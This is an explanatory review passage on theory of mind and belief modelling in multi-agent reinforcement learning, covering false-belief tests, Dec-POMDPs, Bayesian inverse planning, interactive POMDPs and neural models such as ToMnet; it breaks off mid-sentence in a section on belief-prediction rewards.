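# Theory of mind and belief modelling in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and whether agents' beliefs can track people's views

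## What does it mean for a learning agent to model beliefs?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict what others will do. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Theory of mind becomes relevant when an agent's success depends on a partner, human or artificial, whose knowledge and aims the agent cannot see. For example, a robot may be carrying one end of a table, or a software assistant may have a user who has left part of a request unstated. Researchers have given such agents various ways to represent what a partner believes and wants. It is less clear whether those representations can match the views of the people an AI system serves, and keep matching them over time.

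### Theory of mind in psychology

Premack and Woodruff (1978) coined the term "theory of mind" in a study of a chimpanzee. They wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because the inferences can be used to predict behaviour. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched short videotapes of a human actor failing to reach some bananas. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on the same problem, in which the actor had to take cement blocks out of a box before moving it.

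Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah attributed to the actor both a purpose (he wants the banana) and some knowledge (he knows how to get it). They admitted that this experiment could not rule out the rival accounts. In one of these, which they called empathy, the animal understands the actor's purpose and then picks what it would do itself. Such an animal would have a theory of mind about wants but not about beliefs. The experiment could not distinguish empathy from their proposal because it never required the actor to hold a false belief.

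Psychologists use a story to test whether a child predicts what someone will do from the facts or from what that person believes. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The psychologist then asks the child where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who goes by where the marble is will say the box, and a child who goes by what Sally believes will say the basket. The test needs Sally's belief to be false, because otherwise both children would give the same answer.

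Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first experiment of this type in 1983. They found that typically developing four-year-olds could take the absent character's perspective, according to a 2022 review, *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*. Simply Psychology's *What Is Theory Of Mind In Psychology?* cites a meta-analysis of 178 studies, which found that children usually go from failing to passing between ages three and five. Some experimenters have reported success in much younger children, but large replications and a 2019 meta-analysis found those effects weak and inconsistent.

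AI researchers adopted the concept along with the test. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) pointed out that people understand one another without referring to neurons, and argued that the measure of such understanding is how much it helps with prediction and planning. They also trained a neural network to learn models of other agents from behaviour, whereas earlier work had built such models by hand. Not everyone has adopted their standard, and Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, still described a "ravine" between scientific and engineering accounts of what theory of mind is. The functional definition, which treats theory of mind as attributing mental states in order to predict behaviour, has the advantage that an experimenter can test an artificial agent against it.

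### Reinforcement learning, alone and in a team

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment that is in some state at each moment. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect from taking it and continuing from there, usually with later rewards counting for less. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it tries different actions and adjusts its policy towards those that brought more reward.

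This picture assumes that the agent can see the state, but an agent in a team usually sees only part of it. For example, suppose two robots are pushing a box through a warehouse. The front robot can see which of two doorways is open, and the rear robot can see the label on the box showing whether the contents are fragile. They earn a reward only if they steer to the open doorway at a speed that suits the contents, so each needs information that only the other has. Their radio link is too slow to share everything.

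The standard formal model of this situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it, the model has these parts:

- a set of agents, each with its own set of actions;
- a set of states, with probabilities for where the process starts;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and the actions of all the agents;
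- one reward, which the whole team shares;
- a set of observations for each agent, with the probability of each observation given the actions and the resulting state;
- a time limit, or a discount on later rewards.

An agent's history h is the list of its own past actions and observations. Its policy π(a | h) gives the probability of each action a after that history. Modelling a partner's beliefs is difficult because h does not include the partner's observations.

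### Beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs

A belief, in this field, is a probability distribution that an agent holds over something it cannot observe. The rear robot might give probability 0.5 to "the left doorway is open" and 0.5 to "the right doorway is open". When new evidence arrives, Bayes' rule states how the probabilities should change:

P(state | observation) = P(observation | state) × P(state) / P(observation)

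Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, worked through a small example with a single agent. Four squares lie in a row, and the third is the goal. The agent recognises the goal when it stands on it, but the other squares all look alike. It begins with probability 1/3 on each of squares 1, 2 and 4. It then moves east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west. If it runs into either end of the row, it stays put. Before it looks around, its probabilities for the four squares are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. It then looks and does not see the goal, which is impossible on square 3 and certain everywhere else, so the probability of square 3 drops to zero. Dividing the remaining numbers by 0.667, the total probability of not seeing the goal, gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without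 seeing the goal, the probability of square 4 is 0.736.

A lone agent needs no memory beyond its belief. Kaelbling and colleagues noted that once the agent has computed its belief properly, more detail about its past would add no information about the current state. They could therefore divide the agent into a state estimator, which maintains the belief, and a policy, which chooses actions based on it.

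In practice, few agents update their beliefs with Bayes' rule. The rule requires the probabilities of transitions and observations, and Amato writes that the vast majority of cooperative methods learn no model of either. Many agents instead pass their observations through a recurrent network, a neural network whose internal state carries over from one step to the next. Any belief such an agent holds is in that internal state, and finding out whether one is there takes an experiment.

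*Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out that in a Dec-POMDP, which models a team of agents, a single estimate of the state is not generally enough to summarise an agent's history. In the warehouse, the right move for the rear robot depends on what the front robot is about to do, which depends on what the front robot has seen and concluded. So the rear robot needs a first-order belief, which is about the world (is the left doorway open?), and a second-order belief, which is about someone else's belief about the world (does the front robot think the box is fragile?). Since the front robot is in the same position, the same reasoning leads to beliefs about second-order beliefs, and so on without a logical stopping point.

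People can comfortably follow only a few levels of thoughts about thoughts. Premack and Woodruff gave the example "Harry doubts that Mary knows that John thinks he will win", and put the limit at about four levels. Psychologists number the orders one lower than the number of nested beliefs. They call the Sally question a first-order task, although a child who answers it correctly holds a belief about a belief. Second-order tasks ask what one character thinks another character thinks, and children can do these at about six or seven.

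The regress makes planning hard to compute. Suppose two agents each have two actions and receive one of two observations at every step. Over three steps, an agent can have 7 possible histories, which allows 128 deterministic policies, or 16,384 for the pair. Over five steps there are 31 histories, and the pair has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint policies. Some methods avoid listing every policy, but *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) proved that no algorithm can solve every problem of this kind in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. The worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time, compared with single exponential time for one agent. Practical systems therefore rely on approximations, including in how their agents model one another.

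### Predicting choices that are not always the best

A belief about what a partner knows does not yet predict what the partner will do. For that an agent needs some model of choice, and a model in which people always pick the best option fails the first time somebody slips. The usual repair is to treat the partner as noisily rational: better actions are more likely, but not certain. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value), so for actions with values Q,

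P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / the sum of exp(β × Q) over all available actions

The number β is the rationality coefficient. If one route is worth 1 and another is worth 0, a traveller with β = 0 picks at random, choosing the better route 50% of the time. This rises to 73% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5, and approaches 100% as β grows without limit. These probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the difference in value, so an observer can't tell from the choices alone whether someone cares a great deal but chooses carelessly or hardly cares but chooses carefully.

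*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) traces the noisily rational model of choice through psychology, economics and AI. It shows that many kinds of human behaviour, including switching a robot off, can be evidence of what a person wants if an observer treats them as noisily rational choices. The observer uses the model as the likelihood P(observation | state) in Bayes' rule, where the observation is the person's choice and the hidden state is the person's aims. Bayesian models of theory of mind also infer what the person believes.

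*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) justifies the exponential with an argument that goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. It assumes that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference in their values, regardless of the other options. With three or more actions, the ratios have to multiply consistently (a to b, times b to c, equals a to c), and the only increasing functions that allow this are exponentials. Luce was describing how people choose, while Pitis uses the result to prescribe how an artificial agent should choose. The assumption is weak for options that resemble each other. For example, a commuter who is indifferent between car and bus takes each half the time. If the bus company paints half its buses red, the formula treats them as a third equal option, and the car's predicted share falls to a third although nothing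 the commuter cares about has changed.

A more serious weakness is that β describes random errors, but people also err systematically. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known biases, such as short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events, and tried to infer what they wanted from their behaviour. They used simulations because inferences about real people can't be checked against a known answer. An observer that treated a biased person as noisily rational could infer their aims less accurately than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. With the right model of the bias, though, some biased behaviour revealed more about the person's aims than perfectly rational behaviour did.

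Developers also use this rule to train chat assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fit a reward function to people's comparisons between pairs of answers, using the formula above for the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. They usually hold β fixed, but *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying it with the expected reliability of each comparison. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that no value of β is adequate, because people act for reasons, and a model must represent those reasons to recover people's values. Chan and colleagues' results lend some support to that view, though they concern a few formal biases and not reasons in general.

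### Training together, acting apart

Most cooperative agents learn through centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use any information, including the true state and every agent's observations and policy. After training, each agent acts only on its own history.

Value decomposition networks, which Amato describes as the start of a popular line of methods, are one way to do this. Each agent has its own value function, which takes only that agent's history and action as input. During training, the algorithm adds these functions together and adjusts them until the sum predicts the team's reward. After training, it discards the sum, and each agent takes the action that its own function scores highest. In the warehouse, training could use both the doorway and the label, but the trained rear robot would have only the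 label and whatever it could infer from the front robot's movements.

This arrangement is the most common, but it is not always the best. Amato reports that agents trained separately sometimes do as well or better, and that scoring actions by the hidden true state, a frequent shortcut, is unsound in general and can hurt performance.

Training agents together can be a problem for theory of mind because they adapt to one another's policies. Each may respond correctly to its partner's moves without being able to interpret moves in general. This does no harm while the partners stay the same, but no simulator contains the policy of the particular person an agent will later work with, or that person's beliefs.

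### Three questions about people's views

Here, a stakeholder is a person whom a system serves or affects, and a stakeholder's views are what that person believes to be true and what they value. An agent tracks those views if it stays accurate about them as they change for the person's own reasons. We can ask separately whether the agent's model matches what people believe (belief alignment), whether it matches what they value, and whether the agent acts on it. Success on one of the three does not imply success on another. Value alignment means that the aims an agent pursues for a person agree with what that person values, so it depends on both an accurate model and whether the agent acts on it.

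Suppose Ruth sets out at half past five for a pharmacy that she thinks closes at six but that closed at five. The assistant on her phone may correctly infer what she believes about the closing time but wrongly infer that she is going to the bakery next door. Or it may infer that she needs medicine but wrongly assume that she knows the real hours, in which case it has no reason to warn her. Her behaviour alone will not always reveal the mistake, because people act on beliefs and values together, and an observer who is wrong about one can still explain what they do by being wrong about the other. For example, an observer who assumes Ruth is going to the pharmacy and knows it is closed might wrongly conclude that she is going because she enjoys the walk.

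The assistant may also get both her belief and her purpose right but still stay silent, because its training penalised interruptions. Kaelbling and colleagues divide an agent into an estimator and a policy, and this can happen when the estimator is accurate but the policy, shaped by reward, uses the estimate for something else or ignores it.

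## How can an agent work out what another believes from what it does?

Beliefs affect what people do, so an observer can infer them from actions even though it can't observe them directly. To do this, the observer models how beliefs and desires lead to actions, then uses Bayes' rule to work out which beliefs and desires probably led to the actions it saw. Cognitive scientists call this Bayesian theory of mind. It uses the noisily rational model of choice, but the observer has to infer what the person thinks is true as well as what the person wants.

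### One action, two explanations

Suppose Alice wants either some fruit or a knife. One is in box A and the other in box B, and Alice has a belief about which is where. An observer who knows nothing else gives each of the four combinations of desire and belief a probability of 0.25. Alice goes to the box where she believes the item she wants is with probability 0.9, and to the other box with probability 0.1. She walks to box B.

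| Alice wants | Alice believes | Probability before | Chance of walking to B | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fruit | fruit in A, knife in B | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| fruit | fruit in B, knife in A | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| knife | fruit in A, knife in B | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| knife | fruit in B, knife in A | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Two opposite explanations now have probability 0.45 each: Alice wants fruit and thinks it is in B, or she doesn't want fruit and thinks it isn't in B. The observer has learned how her want and her belief are probably related, but the probability that she wants fruit is still 0.5, and so is the probability that she thinks the fruit is in B. If she walks to B again without having looked inside, each explanation rises to 0.494, so the observer still can't tell which is right.

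The observer needs other information to break the tie. If it learns that Alice saw someone put the fruit in B, only the second and fourth rows remain possible, and the probability that she wants fruit is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. Her reaction to new evidence can also break the tie. Suppose instead that she opens B, finds fruit, closes the box and walks to A. She now knows where everything is, so the walk to A makes it 0.9 probable that she wants the knife. Working back, the observer can infer, without being told, a probability of 0.82 that she started with the false belief that the knife was in B.

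Ruth's walk to the closed pharmacy was ambiguous in the same way. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives a similar case of a student who finds the library locked on a Sunday. Context can help there too. If he is carrying a book due tomorrow, he may well have known the library was closed and come to use the night drop box. The difficulty is not limited to small examples, since there is a proof that behaviour alone does not determine what a person values.

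### Testing the model against human observers

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) used Bayesian inference to work out people's goals from their movements. The 2011 model added beliefs that could be uncertain or false. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) described this model in full and compared it with simpler ones.

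For a single action A, the observer computes

Pr(B₀, B₁, D, O, S | A) ∝ Pr(B₀, D, S) × Pr(O | S) × Pr(B₁ | O, B₀) × Pr(A | B₁, D)

Here S is the situation, D is what the actor wants, O is what the actor sees, and B₀ and B₁ are the actor's beliefs before and after looking. From left to right, the factors are the observer's initial guess, a model of eyesight (the actor sees whatever is in the line of sight), a model of learning (the actor updates by Bayes' rule), and the noisily rational model of choice, with a small penalty for each step the actor walks.

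The experiments used cartoons of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots and three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican. In one cartoon, the student can see the Korean truck but not the far spot, which is behind a building. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had thought the Mexican truck was probably round the corner, although no Mexican truck appears. The model gave the same answer, for the same reason that Alice's return to box A pointed to the knife.

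Sixteen people rated the student's desires and his initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. In another experiment, 176 people saw only the path of someone looking for lunch and had to work out where three food carts stood. Baker and colleagues correlated each model's predictions with the average human judgement; a correlation of 1 would be a perfect linear fit.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of the carts |
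|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Actor always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model did best overall, but on beliefs it did no better than the movement cues, a simple rule such as "he walked towards it, so he thought it was there". Baker and colleagues point out that the rule's predictions fell into two clusters and missed the finer variation, and that they had to fit its weights separately for each experiment. Still, the model's clearest success with hidden information came in the cart experiment, where they told participants in advance which food the person preferred, so participants were in the position of an observer who already knows Alice wants fruit. The figures of 0.91 and 0.78 seem to come from the same experiment as the 0.90 and 0.76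 published in 2011, since the participants and design match, so they should not count as a separate confirmation.

Baker and colleagues suggested in 2011 that beliefs are harder to infer than desires because they are less directly tied to actions. For example, someone who wants a drink reaches for the glass, but no movement shows as directly what she believes is in it.

These correlations measure agreement with human observers. The student in the cartoon had no beliefs, so nobody could check whether the observers or the model were right about him. Baker and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that people might assume others are acting rationally when they aren't, and a model that copied people's judgements would then copy the mistake. They expected the inferences to be accurate mainly for simple movement towards things like food. Five further cartoons showed the student taking a detour that no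 combination of beliefs and desires could explain. These produced most of the model's largest errors in the 2011 analysis. The 2017 analysis left them out, but an agent that serves people will have to deal with odd behaviour too.

*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) later applied the same kind of model to the food trucks, using a single snapshot of the student instead of his whole path. The model again inferred that he preferred the absent Mexican truck. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) used this kind of model to evaluate sentences about what someone believes. Its evaluations matched human judgements much better than those of models that left out mental states.

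### When the other agent is also modelling you

In the food-truck example, the observer is outside the scene and the student never considers what the observer thinks, but partners in a shared task do consider what each other thinks. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extended single-agent planning theory to this case with the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or I-POMDP. An I-POMDP describes the problem from the viewpoint of one agent, which may have its own aims and may never have trained with the others, whereas a Dec-POMDP describes a whole team with one reward.

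The main difference between an interactive POMDP (I-POMDP) and an ordinary POMDP is that the agent has a probability distribution over pairs, each consisting of a state of the world and a model of the other agent, rather than over states of the world alone. Some of these models are crude, such as one in which the other agent picks each action equally often. Others, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call intentional, include the other agent's own beliefs and preferences and assume that it acts rationally on them. After every step, the agent works out what the other agent would have done under each model, what it would then have observed, and how its beliefs would have changed. Neither agent can observe the other's mind directly, and each can change what the other believes only by changing something the other can observe.

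They illustrated this with a game in which two agents face two doors. One door hides a prize worth 10, and the other hides a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. On each turn an agent may open a door or, for a penalty of 1, listen for a growl. The agent hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Whenever either agent opens a door, the game puts the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

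An agent that has heard two growls from the left can be 97% sure the tiger is on the left, and opening the right-hand door is then worth 6.7 on average. But if the other agent opened a door between the two growls, the first growl is no longer evidence of where the tiger is. The agent can then be only 85% sure, and opening the right-hand door would lose 6.5 on average. To work out whether the other agent opened a door, it can listen for a creak, which is a 90% reliable clue. It can also reason that the other agent would have opened a door only if it was confident about where the tiger was, which requires a belief about the other agent's belief.

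Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the regress by defining the models in levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models of the other agent, so it holds second-order beliefs. A level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 models, and so on. The student watching for food trucks is at level 0, and the person watching the student is at level 1.

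Each extra level of reasoning requires much more computation. If an agent considers M models at every level, reasoning at level l means solving on the order of M^l planning problems. With ten models, that is 10 problems at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3, and each one may be hard to solve. Without a limit on the levels, nobody can compute the exact solution, because an agent would need a complete model of another agent that itself contains a complete model of the first. A finite agent therefore always risks meeting a partner that reasons one level deeper than it can represent.

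### Keeping the cost down

The simplest remedy is to stop nesting beliefs at level 1 or 2. Within a given depth, an agent can also replace exact probabilities with samples. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) does this with particles, each of which is one concrete guess about the world and the other agent's state of mind. The agent updates each particle by predicting what the other agent would do and then observe. It scores the particles by how well they explain what it has just observed, and replaces low-scoring particles with copies of high-scoring ones. This takes much less computation than exact updating, but each nested belief needs its own particles, so with 100 at every level, two levels take 10,000 and three take a million.

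Another remedy is to give the agent a fixed list of partner types and have it infer only which type it has met. Suppose a robot shares a doorway with people who are either cautious, and give way 80% of the time, or hurried, and give way 20% of the time. It starts with even odds. After someone gives way twice, the probability that this person is cautious is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. This method is fast, takes little computation, and works well if the list describes the agent's partners accurately. If the person gives way only to robots carrying something, the robot still divides all the probability between cautious and hurried, and it becomes confident in a wrong type.

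Doshi and co-authors shorten such lists by clustering models that probably behave alike and keeping a few representatives. This loses little if the aim is to predict actions. But two models can behave alike and still attribute different beliefs to the partner, so an agent with a shortened list may predict its partner's actions well without representing what the partner believes.

### Two versions from 2025

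Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, let the agent learn how deeply its partners reason. In their framework, a level-0 player acts at random or by a simple rule, and each higher level plays the best response to the levels below. The agent assumes that levels follow a Poisson distribution, which a single number λ describes, the average level. Its uncertainty about λ follows a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, which makes the update very simple. After m rounds in which the partner played at levels k₁ to kₘ, the new estimate is

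λ = (a + k₁ + … + kₘ) / (b + m)

With a = 3 and b = 2, the agent starts by expecting an average level of 1.5 and gives level 0 a probability of 22%. After three rounds of level-0 play, the estimate falls to 3/5, or 0.6, and the probability of level 0 rises to 55%.

Zhu and colleagues left experiments to future work. The formula also assumes that the agent can tell from a round of play which level the partner used, although different levels will often choose the same move. Every player in their framework sees the true state of the world. The agent can therefore be uncertain about its partner's reasoning and goals, but it cannot represent a partner who, like Sally, is mistaken about where something is.

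*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that allows for false beliefs. In active inference, an agent scores each plan by how well the expected outcomes match its preferences and how much it expects to learn, with no separate reward for exploring. In this model, the agent has one set of beliefs about the world and another about what its partner believes about the world. To plan, it predicts the partner's move from the beliefs it attributes to the partner, chooses its own best reply, predicts what each of them would then observe, and repeats this a few steps ahead. It relies only on observed behaviour, whereas some earlier active-inference agents shared information about their beliefs with one another.

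They tested it in two tasks on a grid of nine squares, pairing an agent that had theory of mind with an ordinary partner. In the first task, the two had to swap corners. When both agents were ordinary, they took the short route through the centre, collided and stayed stuck, but the agent with theory of mind expected this and went round. In the second task, both agents knew of an apple in one corner. When both were ordinary, they both went for it and one got nothing, but the agent with theory of mind left it to its partner and found another apple.

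This is thin evidence. Pitliya and colleagues showed illustrative runs without averages or statistical comparisons, and they gave the agent its partner's goals, which makes the partner's beliefs easy to infer. In the swapping task, the ordinary agents assumed that the other moved at random, so any model that expected the other to head for its goal would have had an advantage. In the apple task, both agents started with the same knowledge, so an agent that assumed its partner shared its beliefs would have made the same opening prediction. The task therefore barely tested the separate set of beliefs, which is the interesting part of the design.

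### When deeper reasoning pays

The most systematic evidence on depth comes from a negotiation game called Colored Trails. Players move across a board of coloured tiles and must hand in a chip of the matching colour for each tile they step onto. They score points for getting close to a goal tile and for any chips they have left, so trading is often worthwhile. *Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) studied a version in which two players made alternating offers and neither knew the other's goal.

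The agents built by de Weerd and colleagues differed in how deeply they reasoned about their partners. A zero-order agent learned from experience which offers partners tend to accept, without attributing any thoughts to them. A first-order agent considered what its partner wanted and believed. A second-order agent also considered what its partner believed about it. First-order reasoning helped only a little, while second-order reasoning helped a great deal. De Weerd and colleagues attribute this to the fact that an offer also reveals what the proposer wants, which a second-order agent can take into account when choosing its offers. In their earlier work with single offers, both first-order and second-order reasoning had helped, but deeper reasoning gave no general further advantage.

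How much depth helps also depends on how quickly the game changes. In a three-player version with one-shot offers, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, had agents play repeatedly in settings that ranged from the same board and goals to a new board and new goals every time. Theory of mind helped agents little when nothing changed, because a zero-order agent could learn by trial and error which offers worked. When boards and goals changed, that experience was out of date, and agents that reasoned about what others wanted scored higher.

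*Learning Theory of Mind for Multi-agent Planning* (Zhao, 2020) reports a similar contrast in a simulated police chase. The police agent had to catch a thief who did not know which of the other figures was the police. Zhao's agent learned to approximate, with little computation, how the thief's suspicions would change after each move. It did no better against a slow thief than agents that ignored the thief's beliefs, because chasing the thief was enough. But it caught a fast thief almost every time by avoiding suspicion, while the other agents revealed that they were the police.

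Results are more mixed in cooperative settings. In *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) penalised agents for giving a partner less than they thought the partner expected. These agents cooperated more when they kept updating their beliefs about what the partner expected. But de Weerd and colleagues describe simulations by Devaine and colleagues in which deeper reasoners drove out all others in a competitive game of hide-and-seek but not in a coordination game, where the population settled at two-thirds second-order and one-third first-order agents.

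An agent can also reason too deeply for its partner. De Weerd and colleagues report that Camerer and colleagues estimated that people use about 1.5 steps of this kind of reasoning on average across a range of one-shot games, although people go deeper when the game is simple or when they play it repeatedly. An agent that plans for a level-3 partner will therefore often attribute thoughts to a person that the person never had. De Weerd and colleagues' agents infer the partner's depth of reasoning from its behaviour instead of assuming a fixed depth.

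## How can neural networks learn to model other agents?

The methods described so far start from a hand-written model of the other agent. A neural network can learn such a model from examples, but training requires a target to compare its predictions with, and a record of behaviour does not contain the beliefs behind it. Researchers have therefore trained networks to predict substitutes for those beliefs, such as the other agent's next action, what it was seeing, or the true state of the world. The choice of substitute largely determines what the network learns to represent.

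### Predicting from the outside

Rabinowitz and colleagues built their Machine Theory of Mind network, or ToMnet, as an observer. It watches agents move around a small grid and predicts what they will do, without taking part itself. It has three components:

- The character net reads an agent's earlier episodes, turns each into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The result, called an embedding, summarises what this agent is generally like.
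- The mental-state net reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode, along with the character embedding, and produces a second embedding.
- The prediction net takes both embeddings and the current state of the grid. It outputs probabilities for the agent's next action and for the object it will end up taking, and an estimate of where it will spend its time.

The training signal is what the agent did next. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained all three nets together on many different agents, so the network's weights came to hold what those agents had in common, and each embedding held what was particular to one agent. The weights work like the initial guess in Bayes' rule, and the embeddings like the update. In a simple case with a known Bayesian answer, the network's predictions came close to it. The network also learned to use effort as evidence of what an agent liked. If an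 agent had gone a long way for an object, the network predicted that the agent would do so again, but if the agent had taken the nearest object, the network's predictions about its preferences were less certain.

The false-belief test used agents that could see only a five-by-five window of the grid. Each agent had to visit a certain square before collecting its favourite object. When it arrived, the objects sometimes swapped places. If the agent could see the swap, it usually did not go back to where the favourite had been. If it couldn't, it went back there, like Sally going to the basket. ToMnet received the whole grid as input, including the swaps that the agent missed, but still predicted that the agent would go back to the old place. It did not learn a sharp limit to the agent's vision, and somewhat overestimated how much distant swaps would affect the agent's behaviour.

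Rabinowitz and colleagues were most surprised that the network showed the same pattern when its training data contained no swaps. They concluded that an understanding of false beliefs can arise from watching competent agents. However, the network would show a similar pattern if it had learned only that distant changes rarely affect an agent's next move.

So far ToMnet could predict only behaviour. To extend it to beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report where they believed each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict those reports from behaviour alone. It correctly predicted that agents with narrower fields of view would report more false beliefs. But this method needs other agents' beliefs as training data, and the researchers doubted that it would scale in that form.

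### Moving the model inside an agent

Unlike ToMnet, which observes everything and never has to act, the agent in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2021) has to act, and it models its partner using only its own observations and actions. A recurrent network, the encoder, turns the agent's history into an embedding. During training, a second network, the decoder, reconstructs the partner's current observation and action from this embedding, and its reconstruction errors are the training signal for the encoder. The decoder isn't needed after training. The policy takes the agent's current observation and the embedding as input, so the agent needs no data from its partner when it acts.

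In one of their games, two agents must each go to the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour. They can send each other messages. The partner sees the agent's colour, so to reconstruct what the partner sees, the encoder has to work out the agent's own colour. After ten steps it identified both the colour and the partner's action more than 90% of the time. In one episode, a red agent first headed towards the blue landmark. It sent several different messages, observed how its partner reacted, and then turned towards the red landmark.

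Papoudakis and colleagues also tested the agent in a foraging game and a chase. In all three games, its average reward was closer to that of an agent with full access to its partner's data than to that of an agent with memory but no partner model. They point out that the method needs a partner whose actions affect what the agent observes, because otherwise the embedding becomes an average of all possible partners. They drew the test partners from the same ten fixed policies used in training, so these results do not show how well the agent would do with a new partner. The decoder's target is what the partner sees and does not include what the partner concludes from it.

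### Learning beliefs about beliefs

*Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Moreno, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) addresses that missing step. Each agent first learns to predict the true state of the game from its own history, which gives it a first-order belief ("zeroth-order" in the paper). Then, still in training, the agent runs its belief network on the other player's recorded history to find out what it would have believed in that player's position. It gains a second-order belief by learning to predict the result from its own history alone, which is all it has when it plays.

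The agent represents the other player's belief as a set of samples, and the number of samples matters. Moreno and colleagues showed this with a version of the tiger game. One player listens at two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Half the time the tiger growls, and this player learns which door it is behind. A second player, further away, can hear whether there was a growl but not where it came from, and has to guess whether the first player will open a door or keep listening. After a growl, the second player still doesn't know where the tiger is, but should be certain that the first player does.

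A single sample from the first player's belief can't show whether there was a growl, because it comes out as "left" half the time either way. With ten samples, all ten match after a growl, but after silence they all match only about once in 500 times. Agents trained with ten samples solved the game, while agents trained with one failed badly.

Moreno and colleagues also used a competitive game in which two players collect rocks, paper and scissors, and each does best by countering what the other is collecting. Agents with second-order beliefs earned more than agents with only first-order beliefs, but again only with ten samples. An agent trained to predict its opponent's actions and raw observations did poorly, although Papoudakis and colleagues had succeeded with much the same targets. This is probably because the observations here were images, and Papoudakis and colleagues had warned that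 reconstructing an image gives every pixel equal weight, including irrelevant ones. The successful agents predicted a much smaller target, the number of each item the opponent held. Moreno and colleagues chose this target by hand, so the method depended on their knowing which beliefs mattered.

The training target also assumes that the other player reasons as the agent does. The agent learns to predict what it would itself have concluded from the other player's observations. A person may draw a different conclusion from the same evidence, and then the agent has learned to predict the wrong belief. This resembles what Premack and Woodruff called empathy, except that the agent projects its beliefs instead of its choices.

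### A belief layer, and a reward for predicting beliefs

The beliefs in these networks are hard for a person to read. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) put readable beliefs inside the policy. Their network turns an agent's observation into two lists of numbers. The first, the belief layer b, has entries with fixed meanings, such as "the door is locked". The second, the residual z, holds whatever else the agent needs to act. The rest of the network uses both to choose an action.

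During training, the algorithm compares b with the facts, which the simulator supplies, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. The policy could still ignore b if z contained the same information, so Oguntola and colleagues also minimise the mutual information between b and z, which measures how much one reveals about the other and is zero only when they are statistically independent. They can't compute it exactly, so they train another network to estimate an upper bound and minimise that. They also prevent the task reward from changing the part of the network that produces b, so the agent can't learn false beliefs just because they increase its reward.

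Each agent also predicts the belief layer of every other agent. Suppose a door is locked, but agent A believes it is unlocked. Agent B should then have the first-order belief that the door is locked and the second-order belief that A thinks it is unlocked. (The paper prints these two the wrong way round.) B's prediction earns it an additional reward:

r = r_task + λ r_tom

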